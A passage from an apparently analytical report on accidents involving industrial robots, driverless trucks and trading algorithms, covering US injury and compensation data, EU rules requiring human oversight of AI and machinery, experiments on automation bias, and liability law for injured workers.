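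The researchers also looked for patterns in what the workers were doing, what set off each accident and what contributed to it. They concluded that workplaces need collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, as well as guards. A sensor that reliably detects a whole person may still miss a hand reaching into a gripper. They also recommended measures to limit injuries after contact, giving priority to preventing finger amputations.

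These reports cover only the 32 of 54 states and territories where federal OSHA is in charge, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, a study of the same data. Michigan runs its own safety agency, so the 77 accidents include none from there, although no state had more deaths in Layne's study. Employers write the reports, and Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed accounts.

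### Compensation claims in Ohio

Compensation claims include the minor injuries that other records miss. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses claims from the state's insurance system, which covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076, fewer than half.

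The claims cost $8.3 million in medical care, partial wage replacement and money set aside for future payments. The average claim cost $7,718, but the median was $532. In 917 claims, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Claims for six workers who could never work again cost $4.07 million, or 49% of the total, so one more injury of that kind would have raised the total by about 8%.

| Sector | Claims | Total cost | Average cost |
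|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 808 | $5.48 million | $6,780 |
| Services | 158 | $880,000 | $5,585 |
| Wholesale and retail | 58 | $230,000 | $3,976 |
| Construction | 15 | $1.29 million | $85,821 |
| Transport, warehousing and utilities | 4 | $3,406 | $852 |
| All others | 33 | $420,000 | $12,807 |

The services figure is misleading, because 98 of its 158 claims came from temporary workers whom agencies had sent to manufacturers. With those 98 included, manufacturing sites account for 84% of all claims. The high average in construction comes almost entirely from five falls, slips or trips.

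Only four claims came from transport and warehousing, but this does not show that warehouse robots are safe. Some distribution centres may appear under wholesale and retail, and very large employers tend to insure themselves, which keeps their claims out of the data. The missing claims from self-insured employers may also explain why the data include only one death, although Layne counted six in Ohio over a longer period.

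Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and those in manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Better safety standards may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues suggest, but Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs during the 2000s, and the pandemic disrupted work in 2020. The researchers had no reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate whether the risk to each worker had fallen.

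The study classifies 76% of the claims as involving robots in "collaborative" applications, a figure that needs even more caution. Its definition includes ordinary tasks such as welding and material handling, and few of the new arms that work beside people without a fence were in use during the first half of the period. The high percentage is probably due more to the definition than to injuries from those arms.

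Many of the injuries had nothing to do with a robot acting wrongly. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. Strains, which made up a fifth of the claims, included injuries from lifting robot parts or loading a machine.

The three American studies give very different impressions of mobile robots:

| Records | Cases | Share involving mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 17% |
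| Severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 | 30% |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 6% |

The severe injury reports have the highest share, perhaps partly because they cover the most recent years, when warehouses had many more mobile robots. But the studies also differ in location and in how severe an injury had to be to be counted, so the table cannot establish a trend.

### Driverless trucks

NHTSA's monthly crash data cover driverless freight trucks along with taxis and test cars, so anyone who wants a figure for freight has to pick out the trucks by make or operator. Searching for "heavy truck" doesn't identify them, because that entry describes the other party to the crash, such as an ordinary truck that hit a driverless taxi. Duplicates also need to be removed, since a manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash.

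A crash in April 2022 shows why the causes of incidents matter as much as their number. A truck being tested by the company TuSimple on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona, suddenly turned left and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. The people on board had switched on the automated system without restarting it properly, and the truck then carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error. Outside engineers replied that the software should never have accepted such an old command. Their diagnosis is more useful, because a simple check on the command's age would have prevented the turn whatever the crew did.

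Regular long-distance freight runs without a driver began in the United States only in 2025, so it will be some time before the number of deaths is a useful measure of their safety. Large trucks are involved in somewhat fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 100 driverless trucks each covering 100,000 miles a year would have a fatal crash only about once every six years. Minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but NHTSA does not collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

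### What the public learns about trading errors

Trading programs leave far more complete records than robot arms because exchanges and firms log every order. Very little of this data becomes public, and the public data comes from several sources.

| Public record | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement order | The causes and cost of an error at one firm | Errors that broke no rule or that the regulator did not pursue |
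| Exchange notice | Which shares stopped trading, or which trades the exchange cancelled | The firm and program responsible |
| Company announcement | A loss large enough to matter to shareholders | Smaller losses, and often the technical cause |
| Anonymous totals of IT incidents | How many serious incidents firms reported | The firms' names and the details of any faulty algorithm |

None of the main reporting duties requires a trading firm to publish an error that loses only the firm's own money. Firms have good reasons to keep quiet, since an account of the error could reveal a trading strategy, worry clients or invite a lawsuit. Firms might also report less candidly if a regulator published every report. A public database of trading algorithm errors would face all of these problems, whereas OSHA can publish an injury report without revealing much about how a factory makes its products.

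The known cases are a biased sample. Knight's accidental $7.5 million loss in 2011 and Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018 appear in regulators' accounts of later, much larger errors at the same firms. Without those larger errors, the public might never have learned the details of the smaller ones. Other firms have probably had losses of this size that nobody outside them has heard about, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

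Enforcement orders also appear long after the errors they concern. If regulators take as long as they did with Knight and Citigroup, an error from early 2026 may not appear in an order until 2027 or 2028. A lack of recent cases is therefore weak evidence that controls have improved.

Money is a poor basis for comparing errors in finance with errors in factories. Knight lost more in one minute than Ohio's insurance system paid or set aside for 20 years of robot-related claims. But Knight's loss fell mainly on a company and its investors, while the Ohio figure does not include a value for pain or for a life spent unable to work.

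### Databases of AI incidents

Two public databases collect reports of AI failures of every kind. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Its editors group the articles about each event and publish the event as an incident if an AI system was allegedly involved in harm or near harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which is more automated. Software gathers news articles, and an AI model sorts the events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could.

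One of the monitor's finance entries, the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, covers Breeden's warning that trading agents acting alike could make markets more volatile. The entry's AI-generated explanation is correct that nobody has yet been harmed, and it classifies the warning as a hazard. But the entry also lists "Economic/Property" as a type of harm, and businesses and the general public as affected. Anyone counting financial AI failures by those labels would wrongly include this speech.

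The AI Incident Database interprets AI broadly, so some of its incidents belong in a history of automation but are not good evidence about learned models. One is the 2010 flash crash, in which a large sell program followed a simple rule about trading volume. Another is the death of a young contractor at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, when an industrial robot crushed him against a metal plate.

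Both databases depend on what journalists cover. A death at a famous car maker is reported around the world, while a finger amputation at a small plastics factory may not even reach the local paper. A trading error that a firm keeps private cannot appear. Software may also count one event as two if newspapers describe it differently. The databases are useful for finding examples, but the number of entries for a sector does not show how often its systems fail.

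### Why nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as the hours people spend near running robots. Both are missing for most workplaces.

For most of the period, official injury data had no separate code for robots. The codes sorted machines by purpose, so a robot that moulded plastic could share a category with a machine that had no robot. NIOSH complained of the "lack of standard classification codes" in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2019). Schoonover and colleagues describe investigators in Washington state who had to search injury records by keyword.

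A keyword search can make a fall in deaths look like a rise. Layne found 19 deaths in 1992–2004 and 22 in 2005–2017, an increase of 16%. But the later descriptions were much more detailed, naming the type of robot in 91% of cases, compared with 53% earlier. Nobody knows what share of the true cases the search caught in either period. If it caught 60% in the first and 90% in the second, the true totals would be about 32 and 24, a fall of almost a quarter.

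The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since added a code for "Autonomous or robotic system failure", starting with data for 2023. It should help, but it belongs to a group of codes for safety equipment and practices that failed to protect someone. A robot that runs its normal program and crushes a technician inside the fence has arguably not failed, so coders may not use the code for the most common kind of fatal accident. The new codes also distinguish injuries during normal operation from those during maintenance or a malfunction, which may be more useful.

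The new codes also make it harder to compare figures from before and after 2023, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as a break in the series. According to the National Safety Council's *Occupational Profile*, figures for deaths already use the new categories, but those for nonfatal injuries in 2023 and 2024 still use the old ones.

The second problem is that the number of robots doesn't measure how much danger people are exposed to. There are good estimates of how many robots companies buy. OSHA's technical manual, for example, cites more than 40,000 installations in the United States in 2018. But a hundred fenced robots that a technician visits once a month may expose people to less danger than ten mobile robots that share an aisle with them all day. Dividing deaths by the number of robots would make the fenced site look even safer, because it has more robots, but wouldn't show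 whether its safeguards worked.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, a Korean study, counts 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, including 355 in manufacturing. Manufacturers had 89% of the country's industrial robots and 96% of the accidents, or about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. This comparison is rough because only 14 of the accidents happened outside manufacturing, and other sectors may be less likely to report them. The study also gives 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, although its data start in 2009.

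Layne notes that worldwide robot installations rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, while American deaths stayed roughly level. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, unless the count missed far more deaths in recent years than in earlier ones. These figures do not show how far it has fallen, or whether fences, lockout or more reliable machines caused the fall.

### Causes, and the few cases with a learned model

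The strongest finding about cause is the link with maintenance, which the records may understate because some descriptions do not mention what the worker was doing. This finding supports spending on lockout and on safe ways to clear a jam, but it is much less useful for explaining why a robot moved. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* is typical. In June 2017 a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails, and the robot began its cycle, pinned the worker against a conveyor and punctured their chest. The entry draws on one OSHA document and does not record whether the gate had an interlock, whether someone had bypassed it, or who started the cycle.

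Very few of the known cases clearly involve a learned model. Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Suresh and colleagues put only 34 of the Ohio claims in their "autonomous or automatic" category, which does not require a learned model. In one of those cases, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and its wheel ran over his hand. Such vehicles have followed wires or painted lines for decades. In finance, Knight's runaway program and Citigroup's mistaken basket both involved conventional software. The best-documented death to which a learned model contributed is still the one at Tempe in 2018, during a test on a public road.

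This does not mean learned models are safer. The data on deaths end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe injury study in 2022, all before Amazon introduced its DeepFleet model in 2025. None of the three studies classified robots by whether they used a learned model, so their data could easily include an unidentified case involving one.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that accident reports should include the robot's model number so that investigators can find similar accidents elsewhere. Reports on learned systems would also need the software version, because the same arm can run a fixed program one year and a learned one the next.

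## Legal duties to keep a human able to intervene, from 2021

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed two laws on human control of autonomous systems. The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines, including some that learn and some that drive themselves. Both have since become law, but their main duties on human control start only in 2027 and 2028.

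Older rules on emergency stops and kill switches mostly require that someone can stop the machine. The AI Act also deals with what that person understands about the system and whether they trust it too much.

### What the designer must provide

Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the AI system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the firm that uses it, or do both. These must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. The article does not require a person to approve each action, so having someone who watches and can step in may be enough.

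The provider must enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For example, a warehouse might use a program that assigns tasks to workers based on how fast they have worked before.

- The supervisors need to understand what the program can and cannot do, and to notice when it goes wrong. The provider might explain that its estimates are unreliable for new workers, and add a warning for unusually high targets.
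- They need to stay aware of automation bias. After weeks of sensible targets, a supervisor may stop checking them.
- They need to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that someone works at 80% of the average speed or faster than 80% of colleagues, and a supervisor who confuses the two may punish a good worker.
- They need to be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, for example to give lighter work to someone who is recovering from an injury.
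- They need a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Here that might be a fixed list of tasks at ordinary speeds, so that work can continue without the program.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough to make people aware of the problem. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set the share of errors an overseer should catch, or require a trial to measure the share they do catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between provider and user as asymmetric. The provider has the duty to make people aware of the bias, but the firm that uses the system controls much of what makes the bias worse, including workload, the length of shifts and how managers treat someone who overrides the system.

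### What the user must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the duties of the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the firm must tell the provider first, and the provider may then have to report the incident under Article 73. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

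A shift supervisor who can switch off the program only after phoning a manager arguably lacks the required authority. But the article lets firms organise their own staff and does not limit how many workers or systems one person may oversee. A firm could name one trained supervisor for 400 warehouse workers and still meet the article's wording. Spending two minutes a day on each worker's targets would take that supervisor more than 13 hours.

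EU countries may give workers stronger protection, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The EU has already done so for people who work through delivery and ride-hailing apps. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for overriding a decision. Without that protection, staff may go along with a machine because they could get into trouble if they override it and turn out to be wrong, a problem Article 26 does not address.

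### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. High-risk uses include task allocation, performance monitoring and credit scoring, according to INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary of the law's list. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a machine, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before it goes on sale.

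Under the definition the European Union adopted in July 2026, an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months earlier, give the example of a gas appliance. Software that improves combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

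In a factory, a learned model that detects people and stops a robot arm clearly has a safety purpose. So does one that monitors the arm's brakes for wear, if worn brakes could injure someone. A model that chooses how to grip a part has no safety purpose, but it still qualifies if a bad grip could throw a heavy part at a worker. If a fence would catch the part, the case for including the model is weaker, because the guidelines require more than a theoretical danger. Covering these models gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models away from safety functions, which is usually the safer design.

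The condition about outside assessment is harder to apply. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this covers a model that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. If not, a manufacturer could keep a model out of the high-risk class by freezing it, even though the frozen model can still mistake a crouching worker for a box.

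In logistics, software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour is generally high-risk. Fleet software that only shortens robots' routes is probably not, if the robots' own scanners stop them before they hit anyone. Driverless trucks come under vehicle law, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of draft examples, classes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. The list excludes robots that patrol a heating plant, because they can detect a problem but not act on it. This exclusion is based only on the plant's safety, and machinery law covers the risk that a patrol robot runs into someone.

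Algorithmic trading is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, though ESMA notes that the list is reviewed yearly. A trading program is also unlikely to qualify as a safety component, because it is not part of a regulated product and the European Commission does not count purely financial loss as endangerment. Trading programs therefore probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26. The size of a firm's potential loss does not change this, because the act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Programs that decide whether a person gets a loan generally come under both articles.

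| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main rules on human intervention | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model that stops a robot when it detects a person | Yes, if an outside body must assess it | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow | 20 January 2027; additions by 2 August 2028 |
| Fleet software that only shortens robots' routes | Probably not | Machinery Regulation, for the robots | 20 January 2027 |
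| Software that assigns tasks by workers' behaviour | Generally yes | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Generally yes | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Trading algorithm | No | RTS 6, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading | January 2018 |

### The delay of July 2026 and the change for machinery

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The amending law of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

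The same law moved the AI design rules for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, because manufacturers faced having to comply with two laws separately for the same robot. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. As a result, the maker of a learning robot will have to make human oversight possible, but the factory that buys the robot will have no duty under the AI Act to appoint someone with the training and authority to carry it out. Other EU law narrows this gap by requiring employers to train workers who use machines, but that training does not by itself give workers the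 authority to overrule a machine.

### Machines that learn or drive themselves

The Machinery Regulation's own rules apply from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the additions are due. If a machine's behaviour changes through learning, the manufacturer must set limits that the learning cannot change. The control system may not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change a setting in a way that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. A robot arm that stacks boxes could learn a quicker path from the conveyor to the pallet, but it could not learn to reach over the fence or raise its speed limit near people.

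The regulation has further rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless loader in a quarry. The machine must either work in an enclosed area or detect nearby people and obstacles. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These commands work only if the supervisor can see the area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is off.

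These rules rely little on the supervisor's reactions. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when supervised. The supervisor handles the remaining problems, such as a loader stuck behind a fallen rock. Article 14 may demand more of people, because an overseer could be the only safeguard against a wrong output.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires firms that supply "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. Its list of high-impact areas includes energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and loan screening, but has no general category for factory robots or trading algorithms. The Act gives much less detail than Article 14 of the EU AI Act on what the supervisors must be able to do.

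In South Korea, a firm that fails to provide supervision can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the failure. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's AI Act, a large firm that breaches Article 26 could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

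The United States has no general federal law that requires private firms to keep AI under human oversight. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and applies its general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power. In finance, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, but it doesn't specify how fast those staff must act.

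California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, and another in 2025 to prevent employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed all three.

### Experiments on watching and overruling machines

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

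Professional expertise gives only partial protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% and 46% of the time. These radiologists had the evidence in front of them, but a person overseeing a warehouse program may not have it.

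Watching for long periods is also hard. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published tests in which people watched a pointer move in regular steps for two hours and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each later one. They had 12 double steps to find every half-hour, whereas a well-tested machine might go wrong once a month.

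Consistently reliable automation can make the person overseeing it less attentive. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Their 24 participants did two flying tasks by hand while automation handled engine faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they noticed about four fifths. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the automation, and they caught nearly all its failures. Competing work was therefore at least part of the problem, and most supervisors in factories and on trading floors also have other work to do.

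*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, reports that drivers can understand an automated system and pay attention, two of the things that Article 14 promotes, and still crash. The researchers put 76 drivers on a test track in cars that steered and braked with high reliability, then confronted them with a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. They had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and some cars reminded drivers to keep their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

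The exact percentages would not apply to a factory or a bank, because most of these tests used simulations and people with little practice. But the results were consistently in the same direction, and the Citigroup trader's overriding of warnings in 2022 fits the same pattern.

### False comfort and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies and concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also make flawed systems seem legitimate, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. Green would instead require the agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then accept or reject the plan.

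Green writes about government, but a company could use oversight in the same way. A warehouse operator might defend a program that sets an exhausting pace by noting that supervisors can change any target, even if they change only one in a thousand. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Green's proposal would be expensive for small firms, which would have to test their overseers as well as their machines. It seems reasonable where the overseer is the main safeguard, but excessive where a scanner will stop the robot anyway.

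In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little real control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she finds that accounts of human error drew attention away from the design of the controls and the automation.

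The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe fits this argument fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been watching a video. But Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier, and the car's warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to act on it.

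Article 14 could encourage this kind of blame if a company can point to a stop button that the operator failed to press. But the article requires oversight to be effective, so an investigator can also examine whether the operator had enough time and information to use the button. Operators of factory machines will have less of this protection unless national law fills the gap left by Article 26.

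### When a person does help

The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of suspected neglect or abuse to investigate, and a software fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, and they were making real decisions in a job they knew. They overruled wrong scores even though some of these decisions needed a supervisor's approval.

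Training can help if it includes failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the computer make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate the problem. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. A warehouse could occasionally include an absurd target in a supervisor's list, as long as the program withdraws it before it reaches a worker.

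Screen design also affects how often people follow an AI's wrong suggestions. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some designs made people think before they saw the AI's suggestion, for example by having them give their own answer first. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received the suggestion with a simple explanation, but they liked the designs less. A firm that lets staff choose the most convenient screen may therefore get worse oversight. ESMA's advice that traders should retype an order to override a soft block is similarly meant to make them think first.

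Even a careful human reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches a third of the errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions. The review then removes 33 errors and adds 999. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found broadly this pattern when they combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help in tasks where people already did better than the AI.

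If the reviewer can only pause the machine, the 999 mistaken interventions waste working time but put no wrong decision into effect, and preventing 33 accidents may justify the lost time. This favours the Machinery Regulation's narrow list of commands over a general power to replace the machine's decisions, at least where pausing is safe. Managers must also accept many unnecessary stops, because a worker who is reprimanded for each one will soon stop pressing the button.

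On this evidence, oversight is most likely to work if an error develops slowly enough for someone to check it against information that the machine lacks or has misread. That person also needs practice on real failures and permission to stop the machine without first proving it wrong. A risk officer watching a position grow for 15 minutes can meet these conditions, as can a supervisor reviewing task targets before a shift. Someone watching for a half-second robot movement cannot, nor can a trader who has to approve every action of an AI agent, a requirement that the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden considers unrealistic.

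## Who pays for the damage under liability and insurance rules

When neither the controls nor the overseers stop an error, whoever it harms bears the cost at first, and liability rules determine how much of it they can pass on to someone else. An injured worker has the strongest rights. A warehouse owner with ruined stock depends mostly on contracts and insurance, and a trading firm that bought at a wrong price often must bear the loss itself.

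### The worker and the employer

Nearly every US state requires employers to have workers' compensation insurance, which pays for an injured worker's medical treatment and part of their lost wages, typically two thirds, but not for pain. No one has to prove carelessness. If a robot breaks the arm of a worker who earns $1,200 a week, and the worker misses 20 weeks, the insurance replaces about $16,000 of the $24,000 in lost wages.

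In exchange, the worker usually cannot sue the employer, even if the employer was careless. Exceptions are narrow. Michigan allows a suit only if the employer intended the injury, or knew that one was certain to happen and wilfully disregarded that knowledge, so suits like the one over Ronald Adams's death are hard to win. Texas, unusually, lets private employers opt out of the system, but their workers can then sue.

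Germany has a similar system. Statutory accident insurers pay the injured worker, and the employer is generally liable only for intentional harm. In Britain an injured worker can sue a careless employer, and most employers must carry at least £5 million of insurance for such claims.

The American bar on lawsuits protects only the employer, so injured workers and their families sue the companies that made, installed or maintained the machine. If they win, the employer or its insurer can usually reclaim what it has already paid. For example, if a worker receives $300,000 in compensation and then wins $2 million from the machine's maker, the insurer may take back up to $300,000. Jurimatic's *$10.3M Verdict in CT Workplace Injury Lawsuit* describes a Connecticut case in which Mark Garbitini sued Sun Automation Group over inadequate inspections and missing safety upgrades. His employer, Rand-Whitney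 Container, joined the case to recover its costs.

Safety regulators can also fine the employer, but the amounts vary widely. In 2016 a robot killed Regina Elsea, aged 20, at the car parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, when it restarted after she entered the cell to deal with a sensor fault. Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the lockout standard, and a judge ordered it to pay $1.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Most of that was restitution to her estate. After a 2015 death in Michigan, state regulators proposed a fine of only $7,000, as CBS News reported in *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*.

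### Suing the company that built the line

The Michigan case shows how hard it can be to find someone to sue. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a plant that made trailer hitches. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes a line with six zones separated by walls that moved up and down. Pressing a button outside a zone stopped its robots and raised its walls, while the other zones kept running.

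On 7 July 2015 a robot got stuck reaching over a lowered wall into the next zone. Holbrook should have walked round to that zone's door and pressed its button. Instead she climbed over the wall, which stood 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform, so the second zone stayed live. The sensors in that zone could register a fixture as empty if its part moved by four millimetres. This apparently happened after she freed the stuck robot, and a robot from a third zone swung in with a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line had a new program that shut down all of these zones when anyone opened one door.

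Her husband, William, could not expect much from suing her employer, Ventra Ionia, and Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* notes that the company was not a party to his suit. He sued five robotics, automotive and welding companies instead. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Another left by agreement in 2021. That September the judge released Flex-N-Gate, the Ventra Ionia affiliate that had ordered the line, because both sides accepted that Flex-N-Gate had neither made nor sold the line. That left Prodomax, the integrator that had designed and programmed it.

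The judge had to decide whether the program that controlled the line was a product. William Holbrook argued that it was not, so that he could bring an ordinary negligence claim and avoid the cap that Michigan's product liability law puts on compensation for non-financial losses such as grief. The cap for a death was $500,000 when the state set it in 1995, and it rises with inflation. Victims often want software to count as a product, because many states hold makers strictly liable for defects, meaning that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Michigan, however, does not apply strict liability to product designs. The judge ruled that the program was a product, reasoning that the robots could not have worked as a line without it. The cap therefore applied unless Holbrook could prove gross negligence.

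Prodomax then argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan law, this defence fails if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. A Prodomax manager had testified that even the lowered walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones. The judge therefore found that the company had foreseen what Holbrook did, and the product claims against it could continue.

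Under this reasoning, a company that installs a guard is no worse off than one that ignores an obvious risk, because the test also covers what a company should have foreseen. The ruling did not establish that the line was defective. A court would still have to compare its design with a practical safer one, such as one with the shutdown program that the line received after the accident. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of a defect, because doing so could discourage companies from making repairs. But if the company denies that a safer design was possible, a victim can use the repair to show that it was.

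*Holbrook* was unusual in treating software as a product. The lawyer Eric Alexander thinks it was the first decision to do so under a state's product liability law, and Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) calls it a possible outlier. It looks less isolated since a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app go ahead in 2025. But both rulings came before any trial, and neither binds courts in other states.

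### Strict liability for software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly makes software a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. The maker is strictly liable for death, injury and some damage to property. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day. Older products stay under the old rules, so two robots on the same line may come under different laws for many years.

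A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. For example, a mobile robot might learn to take corners faster and hit someone. Under the old rules, the maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the robot. The new rules remove this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update and was still within the maker's control. The maker has a much better case if it supplied an update and the factory failed to install it.

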